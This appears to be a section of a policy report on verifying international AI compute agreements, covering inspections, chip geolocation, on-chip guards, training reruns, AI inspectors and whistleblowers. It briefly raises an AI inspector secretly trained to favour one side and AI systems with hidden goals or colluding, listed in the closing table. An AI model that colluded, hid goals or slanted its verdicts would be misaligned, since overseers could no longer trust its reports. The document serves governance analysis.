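Finer measurements of power use might show what the chips are doing, since training tends to make it rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies how well a meter outside the chips could detect this pattern when the operator tries to hide it. The study used simulated measurements because it lacked real ones, so inspectors cannot yet rely on this method.

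### Going inside

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective and the most established way to locate chips, but also the most intrusive. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include it, among them the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers put non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers they had already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that equipment works, and suggest identifying some chips by their built-in cryptographic keys. Video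 inspections are cheaper, but the operator might substitute AI-generated footage. The inspector can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack.

Looking at a chip does not show what it is computing. If inspectors cannot verify how hardware is being used, MIRI's draft falls back on switching it off and checking that it stays off. Checking that hardware is off is much easier than telling one kind of computation from another, but leaving it idle is expensive for the owner.

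Visits to declared sites also miss undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it relied on inspecting declared facilities. MIRI's draft therefore provides for up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours.

A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, though a veto would at least make the other side suspicious. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has a safer rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it.

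Companies may resist inspection as strongly as governments do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. It suggests that inspectors could open only a few randomly chosen server racks to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

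Domestic inspections could provide some of the experience needed for verification. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Amodei has proposed putting an independent evaluator inside each American laboratory, with the same access as an employee. Neither arrangement admits foreign inspectors, but both would teach people how to do inspections.

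### Checking where a chip is

A trusted server can check a chip's location from a distance by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass as one in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, because its answer to a Singapore server would take at least 26 milliseconds.

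Ordinary connections are slower than this ideal, so the server has to allow some slack, and a cheat with an unusually fast line could exploit that slack to make a chip seem closer than it is. A cheat might also take over the server. The method does not show what a chip is computing, and it cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse. But it exposes few secrets and is cheap, with Avellar and Grunewald estimating that a server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first.

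American law may soon encourage this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill in early December 2026. Avellar and Grunewald say the act would require location checks on exported chips. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the version a House committee passed in March would not force companies to install location tracking. Either way, an American law would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

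### Putting a guard on the chip

Better hardware could report how a chip is used as well as where it is. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, each chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that monitors its instructions and data. This processor could count operations, prove that a run had stayed within its limit without revealing the model, and stop a run that was about to exceed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cover both new chips with this processor built in and devices that owners could add to existing chips.

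The main difficulty is trusting whoever makes the guard. China and the United States would each worry that a device made by the other contained a hidden way to copy their models or switch off their chips. Both would want to examine the design and then confirm that the finished hardware matched it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that last step among the unsolved technical problems. It also recommends requiring several parties to approve any use of the guard as an off-switch.

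FlexHEGs were still a concept in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand a state trying to cheat secretly. They hope owners could then fit them to existing chips within another year or two. Until then, their agreement would rely on inspectors on site.

### Records of a training run

Inspectors could also confirm how a developer trained a model by repeating part of the training. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and the order of the data. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small numerical differences.

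Rerunning can expose a false record but not a missing one, so inspectors also have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the site could have done. This comparison has to be extremely accurate. If 1 percent of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s is unexplained, the owner might have used the equivalent of 1,000 chips for something else, which is enough to reach MIRI's limit in less than 12 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating how much work a cluster should have done as an open research problem.

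Two papers from June 2026 address these gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes fingerprinting all the data that enter or leave a cluster, which would make it harder for an operator to omit part of the record later. This would provide raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but someone would still have to judge whether that use was lawful. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses readings from the chips. Its classifier correctly identified all new, undisguised workloads on the nine types of chip it had learned from. It would probably be less accurate in real inspections, because operators who cheat would disguise their work.

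These records contain what developers most want to protect, including their training methods and data. The rerun could take place at the developer's site, on a small cluster that both sides guard, so that only the result leaves.

### Inspectors that give only a verdict

Nuclear inspectors have already used a detector to check one narrow fact about a weapon without learning much else about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they distinguished two Soviet missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The missiles looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only one of them.

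An AI inspector might do something similar for software. Both sides would examine the AI and load it onto a sealed computer at the site. The AI would read the code, data and logs, report only whether they complied with the rules, and then be erased.

A yes-or-no verdict contains one bit of information, so nobody could steal a model by collecting verdicts. A thousand verdicts contain 1,000 bits, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contain 8 trillion. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a rival has adopted a particular training method, so the parties would have to agree on the questions in advance.

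An AI inspector's verdict is only as reliable as its judgement. The neutron detector measured a physical property that experts on both sides could check, but no comparable measurement exists of whether an AI system might cause harm. A developer could write code to mislead the inspector, or one side might have secretly trained the inspector to favour that side. If the inspector wrongly reported a violation, the accused country might be unable to clear itself without showing its secrets to people. AI inspectors are the least mature of these methods and would be safest at first if used only to select which sites human inspectors examine.

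### Asking people

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology and can reveal research that leaves no trace in a data centre. MIRI's draft would ban work on better AI chips and research that made general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without such restrictions, developers could get around a limit on compute by using it more efficiently.

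To check the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials would also check indirectly. If inspectors found an unapproved method in a medium-sized training run, or if models improved without more compute, somebody had probably been doing forbidden research.

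The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports on a US bill that would also pay them, giving people who expose illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. Some AI workers might come forward without payment. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 people who work at the leading AI developers urged Washington to develop the means to control, together with other countries, how fast automated AI research proceeds.

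The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each of 200 people on a project has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. A government can lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so relying on insiders to report violations will become less effective just as the research becomes more dangerous.

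Whistleblowing can also expose secrets beyond the violation itself. An employee who reports a hidden cluster may know how the best model works, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit spies under the cover of protecting whistleblowers. The draft lets the researcher's own government supervise interviews, which protects its secrets but may make the researcher afraid to speak.

### What could make the checks obsolete

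Better algorithms are the most serious long-term threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need one twenty-seventh as much after three years. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in 27 days instead of two years. A single discovery can also cut the compute needed sharply, as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, did by a factor of about seven. The draft lets its technical body lower the limits at once in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change.

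Distributed training threatens any verification scheme that relies on finding large clusters. A developer could use 100 sites with 15 H100s each, all small enough to escape monitoring. Together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days if they lost no efficiency, or 78 days if slow connections made them a tenth as efficient. The draft counts sites that work together as one cluster, but nobody would be monitoring these sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that distributed training needs more hardware in total, so a register covering most chips would be hard to evade, and that location checks on enough chips could prevent such training. But newer methods let developers combine different kinds of hardware, including old, unregistered chips.

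The draft currently leaves a gap for heavy use of compute after initial training. It limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit in 73 days. The definitions also do not make clear whether several smaller runs on the same model count together.

Running a model may matter even more. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research on it, so the draft lets people keep using them. That is harder to defend now that agents do much of the work at leading laboratories. Slow connections between chips can prevent large-scale training while still letting models answer questions, but inspectors could not tell whether the questions came from customers or from an automated research project without looking at what the models were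 asked to do. That would expose every user's private business.

### From a suspicion to a response

Under MIRI's draft, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the country has another 24 hours to open the site. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and copy the model elsewhere before the explanation was due.

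This is less alarming than it sounds, because the limit is meant to be far below the danger level. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster would take more than three years to train it. The procedure is therefore fast enough only while the gap between the limit and the danger level stays large. Better algorithms would shrink that gap, as would using existing models for research.

If a violation continues, the council can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence may sabotage the project or attack its hardware without waiting for the council's approval. The attacking party must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but they might break that promise after an actual attack. Like MAIM, MIRI's treaty therefore ultimately relies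 on the threat of force, although inspections would give governments better evidence before they used it.

### What each arrangement needs

Single-actor control also requires searching for hidden clusters, because the controlling state must know that no rival is training a competing model. It may have to find this out without the rival's consent. The table compares the verification needs of single-actor control with those of the four multi-actor arrangements.

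| Arrangement | What someone must verify | Most useful methods | Hardest thing to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Whether a rival has begun a bid for a strategic monopoly, and whether its project is still vulnerable | Satellites and espionage, with chip counts and inspections if the rival agrees | What AI systems are doing inside a data centre, early enough to respond |
| Shared project | That no member is building a rival model or has copied the weights, and that the project runs only what its members approved | Chip registers, joint staff, divided keys and records of each run | Whether a member has taken home ideas or a stolen copy |
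| Negotiated limits | That every project stays within the agreed limits and nobody has a hidden one | Chip registers, inspections, reruns of training and whistleblowers | Small hidden clusters, secret research and the use of existing models |
| Balance among AI systems | That no system or group controls too much compute, and that the systems are independent | Chip registers, records of communication between systems, and tests for collusion | Shared flaws and hidden goals |
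| Single-actor control | For the controlling state, that no rival is catching up; for everyone else, that it keeps its promises | Export controls and intelligence abroad, with independent audits at home | How a future government will use the system |
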